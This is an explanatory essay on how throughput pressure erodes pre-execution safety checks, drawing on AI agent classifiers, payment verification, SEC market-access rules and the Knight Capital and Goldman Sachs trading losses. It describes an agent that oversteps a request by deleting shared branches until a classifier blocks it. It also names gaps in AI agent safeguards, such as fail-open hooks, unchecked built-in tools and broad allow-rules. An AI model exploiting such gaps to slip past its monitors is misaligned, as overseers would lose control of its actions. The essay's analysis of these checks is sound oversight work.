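# How performance pressure leads to the quiet removal of safety checks in automated systems

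## What a check before action does, what it costs, and how it can be weakened

A pre-execution check is a test that an action must pass before it takes effect. A broker's computer compares a stock order with the customer's credit limit before sending it to the exchange. A factory press has an interlock, a device that keeps it from running in dangerous conditions, such as when a guard is open. Software companies test a new version before releasing it to customers. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, and the newest pre-execution checks block some of those commands.

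Every check adds a delay to the action it examines, called its latency. People under pressure to raise throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, therefore always have a reason to look for checks they can remove. They can often remove one without anybody noticing, because on most days it would have stopped nothing. Whether the removal is worthwhile depends on six quantities, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. It also helps explain how someone can remove a valuable check, see no harm for a month and honestly conclude that the check was useless.

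### Checking before and reviewing afterwards

Bank transfers are an everyday example of a check before action. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer verification of payee, a requirement introduced by the European Union's 2024 regulation on instant payments. The bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. According to the European Central Bank (ECB), the payer sees "match", "close match", "no match" or "other" before initiating the payment. The check comes before the payment because an instant transfer must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the order, and the payer may have no way to recall the money before it arrives. If the bank compared the names an hour later, it would discover the mistake but could do little about it.

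The AI case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, and blocks the command if it looks dangerous and the user has not authorised it. In one example, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier blocks the command, so the agent has to find another way or ask. Without the classifier, the branches would be deleted, and a review the next morning could at best find out who has a backup.

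*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, distinguishes guardrails before execution, which decide whether a proposed command should go ahead, from verification after execution, which serves debugging, audit and recovery. Some actions are much harder to recover from than others. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded the harm in agent sessions from 0 to 10, with a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scoring 0 and the leak of a company's entire source code scoring 10. A later review can restore an overwritten scratch file but can't undo a leak.

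Some harm gets past checks made before an action, too. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that lightweight rule-based checks on agents' actions turn silent failures into clean ones from which the agent can recover. Such a check confirms that a command is valid and unambiguous, so a valid command with a harmful effect still passes. Catching such a command takes judgement, usually from a person or a second model, and both are slower and make mistakes of their own.

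### How a check loses force

A bypass is any way for an action to take effect without passing its check, and coverage is the share of all actions that went through the check. The most direct way to lower coverage is to switch the check off. European law lets business customers opt out of payee verification when they submit many payments as one package, and BNP Paribas' *A Major Shift in Payment Processing* recommends that they opt out by default and verify the payees before submitting the package. A milder way is sampling, which means running the check on only some of the actions, such as every tenth one.

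Deferral keeps the check but moves it after the action. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes this as the default for checks on a user's request. The check runs alongside the agent to minimise latency, so the agent may already have used its tools before the check detects a problem. Developers can choose a blocking mode instead, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high.

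*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a safety model that inspects an agent's whole record once, just before the final reply. The laboratory chose this mainly because long tasks can involve hundreds of commands in series, and checking each one would add up to a noticeable delay. However, a check on the final reply cannot prevent damage from earlier commands. Many attacks in one collection did their damage that way, so the laboratory kept only 35 cases from that collection for its evaluation.

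Actions can also bypass a check that is still switched on. In OpenAI's toolkit, the checks on individual tools cover functions the developer defines, but OpenAI notes that they do not cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, applying code patches and operating a computer. Those are among the tools that can do the most damage. Claude Code users can write rules that always allow a certain kind of command, and a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything. Anthropic says auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

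Looser limits are harder to spot because coverage stays at 100%. Most checks make two kinds of error. They stop some harmless actions (false blocks) and let some harmful ones through (misses). Loosening a limit usually reduces false blocks but increases misses. Anthropic published both rates for its classifier, measuring false blocks on 10,000 real commands and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Used alone, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage re-examines the commands the first stage flags. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

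When a check is slow or broken, a system that fails closed stops the action, while one that fails open lets it through. Gatekeeper, a tool from the Open Policy Agent project that vets changes to clusters of servers, fails open by default. According to Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, its rules go unenforced while the checker is unreachable, and the project relies on a later audit to find whatever got in. Open Policy Agent's *Customizing Admission Behavior* calls the choice "a direct tradeoff between availability and enforcement". Claude Code has a similar default for checks that users write themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, only one error code blocks the command and execution continues after any other error, so the command still runs if the check crashes. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed when a review times out. Checks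 are slowest when the system is busiest, so failing open on a timeout reduces coverage under load without anyone having decided to reduce it.

A person whose job is to approve actions can also approve them without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, however. A warning that the user can click through is called a soft block, as opposed to a hard block, which the user cannot override. How well a soft block works depends on how carefully the user reads it. Payee verification is a soft block. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* warns that if a payer continues after "no match", the money goes to the account number as typed and may never reach the intended payee, and that the bank is then not responsible.

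Any of these changes is quiet when it leaves no record that a reviewer would normally see. A line in one programmer's settings file and a timeout in a server log are both records, but reviewers normally look at them only after something has gone wrong.

In the European regulation on instant payments, lawmakers openly removed a check to speed up payments. Many banks had screened both parties to every transfer against lists of people and firms under an asset freeze. The large majority of the alarms were false, but banks could not resolve them within the few seconds allowed, so they rejected the payments. The European Union told banks to stop screening each instant transfer for asset freezes and instead check their own customers at least once a day and immediately after any new freeze takes effect. It published its reasons and required the European Commission to evaluate how well the new duty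 works. An engineer could have sped up the same payments by shortening the time limit on a screening server that lets payments through when it times out, but then there would have been no public decision to evaluate.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth having when the loss it prevents, averaged over all actions, exceeds the time it costs:

p·d·L > c + f·b

The average loss that a check prevents per action is the chance that the action is harmful, times the share of harmful actions the check catches, times the loss from one harmful action. The average loss that the check causes is the delay plus the average loss from false blocks. In a hypothetical example, a team's agent takes 1,000 actions a day.

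| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 50,000 |
| d | share of harmful actions caught | 83% |
| L | loss from one harmful action | 40 hours of repair |
| c | delay per check | 0.5 seconds |
| f | share of harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| b | cost of one false block | 2 minutes |

The values for d and f match Anthropic's published figures, and the other four are made up. The delays add up to about 8 minutes (500 seconds) a day. Four false blocks take another 8, so the team loses about 16 minutes a day to the check. Without the check, a harmful action would get through every 50 days on average and the team would lose 40 hours each time, or 48 minutes a day. The check prevents 83% of that loss, about 40 minutes, so it saves the team about 24 minutes a day overall.

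It won't feel that way to the team, because they see four false blocks every day and one justified block about every 60 days, a ratio of roughly 240 to 1.

The catch rate rests on only 52 cases, and a 95% confidence interval around the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Even at a 30% miss rate, the check still saves 34 minutes a day. The harm rate matters more, because the check loses more time than it saves once harmful actions are rarer than about 1 in 122,000. The half-second delay is long for a check that only applies rules. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a rule-based authorisation system with a median delay of 53 milliseconds, and *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured simple text and tool-call checks at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 milliseconds, using a stand-in for the language model. But even with no delay, this team would still lose 8 minutes a day to false blocks, so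 a faster check can reduce the lost time by at most half.

The same calculation shows that looser limits are sometimes right. Suppose the team ran only Anthropic's strict first stage, with the same half-second delay. It would save about 45 minutes a day by catching more harm but lose 170 minutes by stopping 85 harmless actions, so very few teams would keep it for long.

Deferring the check adds one more quantity to the formula, r, the share of the damage that a later review can undo. If we generously assume that the later review costs nothing and catches the same harmful actions, the advantage of checking beforehand is only p·d·L·(1 − r). In the example, this covers the cost of the check as long as r is below about 59%. Waiting is sensible for edits to files with a saved history, where r is close to 1, but r is close to 0 for a leaked password or a completed instant transfer.

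### What a month without the check can prove

Suppose the team doubts this and switches the check off for a 30-day trial. The agent takes 30,000 actions, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing harm. The chance that none of them does harm is (1 − 1/50,000)^30,000, or about 0.55. So the trial saves about 8 hours and is more likely than not to end without harm, even though the check was worth more than twice its cost.

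Statisticians can judge such a clean record with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's risk at about 3/n when the event has not occurred in n trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without serious complications. If the risk per operation is p, the chance of n independent operations without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, which is close to 3/n for n above 30. The paper applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

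For the team's trial, the upper bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is five times the actual rate. If harm occurred as often as the bound allows, the check would save more than three hours a day. A month without harm therefore can't show whether the check is worthless or extremely valuable. The team would need about 366,000 actions without harm, a full year's worth, to lower the bound to the break-even rate of 1 in 122,000.

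The rule assumes independent actions with a constant risk, so the team can learn little from a month of routine edits about the risk in a week when the agent moves a database. It also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked. If the team would discover only half of all harmful actions within the month, the chance that the trial appears clean rises from 55% to 74%.

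Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using the upper bound as the best estimate. They show that this caution can backfire when the figure is used in a further decision, and they recommend combining the clean record with what people already knew. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a related problem in drug safety, where the rule of three, which regulators require, can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more frequent than it is.

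The objection is a good one, but here it supports the check. A team that has run its check for a year and logged what it stopped will have about six real catches, which implies about seven harmful attempts in 365,000 actions. Adding 30,000 actions without harm moves the estimated rate only from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 54,000, so the clean month hardly matters. A team that never kept a log has only the clean month as evidence.

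### Random sampling and choosing by risk

Checking only a sample of actions reduces the time lost to checks, but it reduces the time they save by the same proportion. For the invented team, checking a random tenth of all actions cuts the daily time lost from 16 minutes to 1.6 and the daily saving from 40 minutes to 4, so the net gain falls from 24 minutes to 2.4. In general, checking a random share s of the actions yields a net gain of s·(p·d·L − c − f·b). It is therefore best to check every action if the expression in brackets is positive, and none if it is negative.

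Manufacturers have known a version of this for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the all-or-none rule of the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, under which a factory, in certain conditions, minimises its total cost by inspecting either every incoming part or none. The conditions include that a defective part makes the finished product fail and that the factory tests the product before it leaves. An exception is likely when the inspector is a person, because someone who sees fewer requests may read each more carefully, which raises d. A random sample can also be used to estimate p, but the estimate is poor when harm is rare. If the team checked 100 actions a day, its sample would contain a harmful one about every 500 days.

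Choosing which actions to check, however, can change p. Baudin (2017) describes this practice in lean manufacturing. A factory accepts shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection, and inspects every unit from new or doubtful suppliers until the situation improves. Suppose that a tenth of the team's actions cause 90% of the harm. Checking only that tenth still saves about 36 of the 40 minutes and takes 1.6 minutes if false blocks are spread evenly across all actions. But false blocks are probably concentrated among risky commands, which look more suspicious. If all four daily false blocks fall within the risky tenth, the time spent rises to nearly 9 minutes. The ratio of time saved to time spent is then about 4 to 1, still well above the ratio for checking everything.

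Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to a classifier for checking. File reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review them later through version control, the saved history of the code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. Skipping the check is safe only if actions are sorted correctly. Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad permission rules will always be incomplete, and an edit to a project file can cause harm if another program automatically runs the file soon afterwards.

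## Stock orders sent without risk checks to save time, and the 2010 rule that ended it

In the invented example, each check delayed the programming team by half a second. In 2009, the checks that American stockbrokers ran on a client's order took about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second), one four-thousandth as long, yet some of the fastest traders still preferred brokers who let them skip the checks. Traders called this "naked" access. By one estimate, it accounted for more than a third of US share trading before the regulator banned it in 2010. Because the ban applied to every broker at once, economists could also measure how the missing checks had affected everyone else in the market.

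### How a client trades under a broker's name

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund that sends its own orders to an exchange uses a broker's market participant identifier, the code that identifies which member an order belongs to. The broker is legally responsible for all activity under its code, so it has good reason to check each order before it reaches the exchange.

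How much a broker sees of a client's orders depends on which of two routes they take to the exchange, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described in the 2010 release that set out the ban. With direct market access, the orders pass through the broker's computers first. With sponsored access, they go straight to the exchange, in some cases with the help of an outside technology company. Naked access was sponsored access with no checks. A broker that offered it might not know what its client was trading and could not stop the trades. The SEC understood that some brokers took their clients' word that suitable controls were in place.

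The checks are mostly simple comparisons. One adds a new order to the client's outstanding orders and rejects it if the total exceeds the client's credit limit. Another compares the order's price and size with preset limits, to catch errors such as typing 2 shares at $2,000 instead of 2,000 shares at $2. Others look for duplicate orders, orders for stocks the client isn't allowed to trade, and orders that break a trading halt. The credit check has to count orders when the client sends them, before they are filled, because a computer can send far more orders in a second than its owner could pay for.

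The SEC worked out what a broker risks without these checks. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 a share, it is worth $6,000, and the total is $720 million. With a credit limit of, say, $10 million, the broker's computer would start refusing orders after the first 1,666, less than two seconds in. Checking all 120,000 orders at 125 microseconds each would take 15 seconds of computing.

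Smaller accidents had already happened. On 30 September 2008, erroneous orders from a single firm drove Google's shares down by as much as 93%. In 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. The SEC listed both among errors connected with market access, but did not say that orders had been sent without risk checks in either case.

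### What the time was worth

Sang Lee of the research firm Aite Group published the delays that traders were comparing. Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, gives these industry averages, which cover the whole trip to the exchange:

| Route to the exchange | Total delay in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary direct market access through the broker | 4,000–8,000 |
| Sponsored access from computers beside the exchange, with checks | 550–750 |
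| Sponsored access without checks | 250–350 |

The checks took about 125 microseconds in total, at 5 to 10 microseconds each, which would be only 2% or 3% of the 4 to 8 milliseconds that an ordinary order needed. A client could save most of that time, and still keep the checks, by moving its computers next to the exchange. Naked access saved a further 300 to 400 microseconds. The checks account for roughly a third of that, and the rest probably came from not passing orders through another company's machine.

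Such small amounts of time were worth money because trading at this speed is a race. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell shares at $20.00 when news arrives that makes them worth $20.02. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, and several fast traders send orders to buy. If one of the buy orders arrives first, that trader makes two cents a share and the others make nothing. On 300 shares that is only $6, but a computer can enter thousands of these races a day. The delay would not matter to a pension fund that plans to hold the shares for ten years.

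In the example's calculation, the drawback of a check was the time it took. Here the drawback is mostly the races lost to competitors, and a trader whose orders go through checks loses only to traders whose orders don't.

The client gained speed, while the broker earned fees but was exposed to any losses the client couldn't pay. Filtered access often cost the client more, according to Lee, which favoured brokers who offered unfiltered, or "naked", access. The SEC knew of brokers who had declined to offer naked access because of its risks, and it warned that without a rule they could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway.

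Naked access had serious defenders who argued, in Lee's summary, that brokers vetted these clients carefully, that the clients typically ran sophisticated checks within limits the broker had set, and that the broker received a copy of each trade afterwards. They also said sponsored access helped smaller firms compete with large brokers, who consistently earned the exchanges' volume discounts. The clients' checks may well have been good, but the clients ran them while the broker was liable if they failed. The copies let the broker check trades only after they were made, and the SEC's $720 million figure shows how much can happen before someone reads them.

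Lee also raised a problem unrelated to speed. Ordinary checks stop a significant share of the harmless orders from strategies that send many orders and cancel most of them. The SEC dealt with this by letting brokers count such orders at less than their full value, if a reasonable model shows that few will lead to a trade and the broker keeps testing the model.

Naked access is usually said to have made up 38% of average daily US share volume. The estimate is Aite Group's, and the SEC cited it from a December 2009 *Wall Street Journal* article when arguing for the ban. Lime Brokerage, which campaigned against naked access, gave a range of 10% to 38% of trading and thought the share of orders sent was probably much higher. There is some reason to doubt the top of that range. In early 2009 a Nasdaq executive said that direct sponsored access could be "in excess of 15 percent" of the exchange's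 volume, whereas Aite put sponsored access at half of the whole market. Naked access was only one part of sponsored access, so if Nasdaq was typical and the executive's figure was about right, 38% is too high, though even 10% would make naked access an ordinary way to trade.

### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC proposed the ban in January 2010 and received 47 comment letters. All five commissioners voted for it on 3 November, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reported. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, had compared naked access to lending your car to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive alone.

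Under Rule 15c3-5, the broker must run its checks automatically before an order reaches the exchange and must reject any order that would break the limits. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the client, and only the broker may decide to change the settings. At least once a year, the broker must review how well the checks work and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

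The SEC required brokers to control the settings because a client who controlled them would in effect be policing itself. Clients can still add stricter limits of their own. The one exception to broker control is that a client that is itself a registered broker can take over certain regulatory checks by written contract, such as watching for manipulation by customers whom only it knows. The credit limits and the checks for erroneous orders must stay with the broker whose code is on the order.

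The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would spend about $114 million, or $83,000 each, setting up to comply with the rule, and almost as much again every year. Several brokers thought this estimate was far too low, and one put the systems alone at more than $2 million a year. The SEC also conceded that the rule would slow orders down, could make shares harder to trade and might hurt small firms, but it judged that the protection justified the expense and these drawbacks.

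Wedbush Securities of Los Angeles, the broker with the $2 million estimate, also made one of the better arguments for a strict rule. It wrote in its letter that certain checks should apply to every order, sponsored or not, "thereby eliminating the performance or speed differential". If every trader in a race starts 125 microseconds later, the same trader wins. A broker that adds a check alone may lose its fastest clients, but when all brokers add it together, those clients have no faster broker to move to, which removes most of the cost to each firm.

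The 2010 rule works only if everybody's checks are equally fast. In November 2011, as the last part of the rule took effect, Markets Media quoted Adam Afshar, head of an automated trading firm, who feared "a two-tier market" in which brokers trade faster than their customers. The rule also covers brokers' trading for their own accounts, but a broker with better technology would still have an advantage.

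### What happened when everybody had to check

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the part of the rule that required brokers to check clients' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them on. It found that the checks added delay and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. Trading then became cheaper for those who remained.

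The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* covers 120 stocks, divided equally among large, medium and small companies, over the four months around 30 November 2011. It measures traders' reaction times from the posting of a new best price on Nasdaq to the first trade against it. After the rule took effect, the share of trades with reaction times between 100 and 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share above 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. The shift was about three times as large in medium and small stocks as in large ones.

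These figures also help to separate the two effects. The range between 200 and 400 microseconds shrank slightly as well, and all of the growth came above 900. If the same traders had carried on as before, only 125 microseconds later, their trades would have moved into the 200–400 range. We would expect this pattern if some of the fastest traders had stopped or switched to a much slower route.

The appendix also tracks how quickly the dealers who post prices on Nasdaq changed or cancelled their offers after a trade on another exchange. The share who did so within three milliseconds rose by about 1.1 percentage points. With fewer fast traders to catch out-of-date offers, dealers lost less. Their loss from prices moving against them in the 15 seconds after a trade fell by 0.007% of the share price, or 70 cents on a $10,000 trade. Competition made them pass on the whole gain, so the cost of trading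 fell and the dealers' earnings per trade did not change.

Prices might have behaved like this every winter, so the researchers ran the same test around 30 November 2012 and found no effect. The US stocks also became easier to trade relative to Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States, although this comparison had to leave out the largest companies and use a cruder daily measure of trading costs.

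An earlier academic paper on the ban, quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), also found improvements. Trading costs fell by 9.6%, and the number of shares on offer at the best prices rose by 41%. That paper credited the improvement to a drop in the number of quotes, while Chakrabarty and colleagues credit the departure of the fast strategies. The two explanations may overlap, since the fast traders probably sent many of the quotes.

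The evidence suggests that the market became slightly better in ordinary times, although the SEC had expected it to become somewhat worse in return for protection against a rare disaster. Naked traders had made part of their profits from speed at the expense of dealers, who charged everyone else more to make up for it. Four months of data are far too little to show whether the checks also prevented disasters.

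### Checks in under a microsecond

The delay soon became much smaller. In September 2012, Flanagan (2012) reported in *Using Hardware to Speed Up Pre-Trade Risk Checks* that vendors were selling specialised chips that took only nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to run the checks required by Rule 15c3-5. An engineer can configure the circuits of these chips, called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), for one task, so an order does not have to wait until a general-purpose computer is free to check it. Matt Dangerfield of the vendor Fixnetix said the choice between speed and risk was a thing of the past.

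WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* reports that another vendor, NanoSpeed, claimed it could check an order's quantity, value and price in less than half a microsecond, 50 to 100 times faster than software. These are sellers' figures for their own products. NanoSpeed's comparison also implies that software took 25 to 50 microseconds, well below Lee's 125, so it may refer to fewer checks or better software. But even if the checks took ten times as long as NanoSpeed claimed, the delay would be only about 2% of the time that a naked order took in 2009.

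A chip can be this fast because each check compares only a few numbers. Recognising manipulation requires looking for a pattern across many orders, which the SEC allows brokers to do after the trade. The chips removed most of the reason to skip the checks required before a trade for the sake of speed, at least for firms that could afford the equipment.

### Wedbush and the settings it did not control

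Wedbush had asked for checks on every order, but it did not put the required controls in place for its own clients. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Wedbush Settles SEC Complaint Over Sponsored Market Access*, it had sponsored clients since 2004 and had about 50, who together traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. In June 2014 the SEC charged that most of Wedbush's market access clients had sent orders through trading platforms whose settings Wedbush did not directly and exclusively control. This went on from July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule, into 2013. Some clients were firms with thousands of overseas traders whom the SEC called "essentially anonymous".

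Before the rule took effect, Wedbush obtained statements from the platform providers that the risk settings were under its control, according to Feldman in *In the Matter of Wedbush Securities Inc*. But the SEC had written in 2010 that a broker may not merely rely on what a technology provider says about its checks. Wedbush also had warnings. Two of its clients had let in a trader who broke into other people's accounts and manipulated prices, and exchanges were asking about possible violations. The yearly review should have exposed the problem, but the SEC charged that Wedbush had not carried out an adequate one.

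It is unclear how much of this was about speed. Clients may have liked the arrangement because orders that bypass the broker's systems arrive sooner. Wedbush's own documented motive was revenue. The SEC's settled order describes the higher commissions and fees that Wedbush earned from high-volume clients. In a parallel complaint, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, alleged that Wedbush made millions from the business and devoted too few resources to controlling it (ThinkAdvisor, 2014).

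In November 2014, the SEC announced that Wedbush had admitted wrongdoing, paid $2.44 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant. At 10 billion shares a month, a charge of about 2.4 cents per 100 shares would have covered the penalty in one month. Two Wedbush officials agreed to pay a total of just over $85,000, without admitting or denying the findings. One was Jeffrey Bell, who had run the market access business and co-signed the 2010 letter. Wedbush stopped offering market access in June 2015, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Wedbush Securities for deficient review of customers' trading activities*.

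### What examiners still find

Nobody can openly sell naked access in the United States any more, but some firms still weaken the checks in less obvious ways. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, in its 2026 report on examiners' findings, lists the current problems. Some firms exempt whole types of order, such as those for the closing auction, from their price checks. Others set credit or size limits that make no sense for their business, or cannot show why they chose them. Some let an exchange set the limits for them, which repeats Wedbush's mistake on a smaller scale. FINRA does not say how many firms have each problem.

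Brokers also sometimes raise a client's credit limit temporarily when the client reaches it during the day. FINRA found firms that did not require approval for these increases, record the reason or make sure the limit was lowered afterwards. If it isn't lowered, the client trades under the higher limit the next day too, although nobody has decided that it should. Missing limits, lifted limits and warnings that staff clicked through also contributed to well-known losses at Knight Capital, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup.

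Raising a limit or exempting an order type mostly reduces the number of legitimate orders blocked by mistake, and none of these changes makes an order noticeably faster. Faster chips fixed the delay that traders complained about in 2009, but they don't prevent mistaken blocks, so a broker whose client calls about a rejected order still has a reason to loosen the check.

FINRA recommends that firms return temporary limits to their old values and check any automatic process that does this. When a soft block stops an order, the employee who releases the order should write down why, and a supervisor should separately review the reasons. FINRA also wants firms to test whether their hard blocks stop an order that breaks the limit. A yearly review that only confirms that the limits exist would miss a block that no longer works.

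## Three trading losses in which checks were missing, lifted or clicked through

Just over a year after brokers first had to comply with Rule 15c3-5, a program at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Goldman Sachs lost $38 million in a similar accident in 2013, and Citigroup's London arm lost $48 million in 2022. Regulators published their findings on all three, so we can see how each mistake got past the checks that should have stopped it and look for signs that someone had weakened a check to save time.

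All three firms settled. In such cases the regulator has to establish that the controls were inadequate, but not why the firm left them that way. A firm could have dropped a check to gain speed without the regulator having any reason to record it, so the absence of a motive from these documents is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. An order to buy 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each, and the router had to stop after the tenth trade. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a very simple pre-execution check for this purpose. A counter added up the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the total reached the size of the parent.

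The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault back nine years. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order had been filled. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody was using Power Peg.

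In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the Power Peg code was gone from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

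The first signs came at 8:01 on the morning of the launch, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. While looking for the cause, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

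Knight had checks, but they were in the wrong places. It examined customers' orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A price limit of 9.5% either side of the market did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the opening, which included all 212. The unwanted shares collected in a holding account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

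Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades were made. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but the holding account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

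Knight had reviewed its controls when the new rule came in, but its compliance staff mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, which was unlikely to reveal missing ones. The firm had another chance to find gaps in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not look at whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

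The SEC's order nowhere attributes Knight's missing checks to latency, though people often describe the firm as having given up its safety checks for speed. Speed did make the accident much larger. The SEC wrote that fast automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Latency would also have been a poor reason for leaving out the check, since by Lee's averages a simple comparison of this kind took 5 to 10 microseconds even in 2009. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build one.

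The record does not show whether a rushed launch caused the weakness, though that is a more plausible explanation. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, only four weeks before it began. But the order does not mention a shortage of time either, and Knight had broken the counter in 2005, long before there was any deadline.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman traded stock options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. One of its systems tried to match customers' option orders with Goldman's own conditional offers to trade, known as axes. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that an axe was supposed to wait inside Goldman's system until a suitable customer order arrived, and never go to an exchange by itself.

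The day before the accident, Goldman switched to a new system that it had not configured properly. The next morning, according to the SEC (2015), the error converted axes into live orders and priced them all at $1. At that price, Goldman would lose money selling an option worth $10 or buying one worth five cents. It sent about 16,000 of these orders to the exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

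Goldman checked the price of each order, but its limits were much wider before the opening than during the day. The SEC called the early limits unreasonably wide and found that limits like the daytime ones would have blocked thousands of the orders. The SEC did not explain the difference in its announcement. Fewer prices are available for comparison before the market opens, so perhaps Goldman wanted to avoid blocking good orders.

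The other safeguard was a set of circuit breakers, which shut off outgoing messages when the system sent them too quickly. They worked, but an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems, lifted them by hand, repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards.

The SEC said he did this because he believed he had the authority and because no one objected, according to the Reuters report in The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reported that he had not asked the options traders for authorisation and that Goldman had not told Mission Control about the new system. The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the breakers, and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand them.

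All this explains why he felt free to lift the breakers, but not what he hoped to achieve. My best guess is that he thought it was a false alarm. A busy morning can exceed a limit on the rate of messages just as a faulty program can, and he had no reason to suspect a program that nobody had told him about.

Goldman stopped creating the orders and began cancelling them before the market opened, but too late to catch them all. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, representing 150 million shares. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but it lost only $38 million because the options exchanges have rules for cancelling or repricing "clearly erroneous" trades. Reviewing the trades afterwards undid about 92% of the possible damage, far more than anyone could expect a review to undo after a password leak. The $38 million loss was still more than five times the $7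 million penalty that Goldman paid to the SEC.

Neither the SEC's announcement nor the reports of its order suggest that the breakers slowed legitimate orders or that anyone had complained about delay. The obvious explanation is a wish to keep the desk trading, since lifting a breaker gets orders moving again, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. If that was the reason, the pressure was for throughput rather than for saving a few microseconds.

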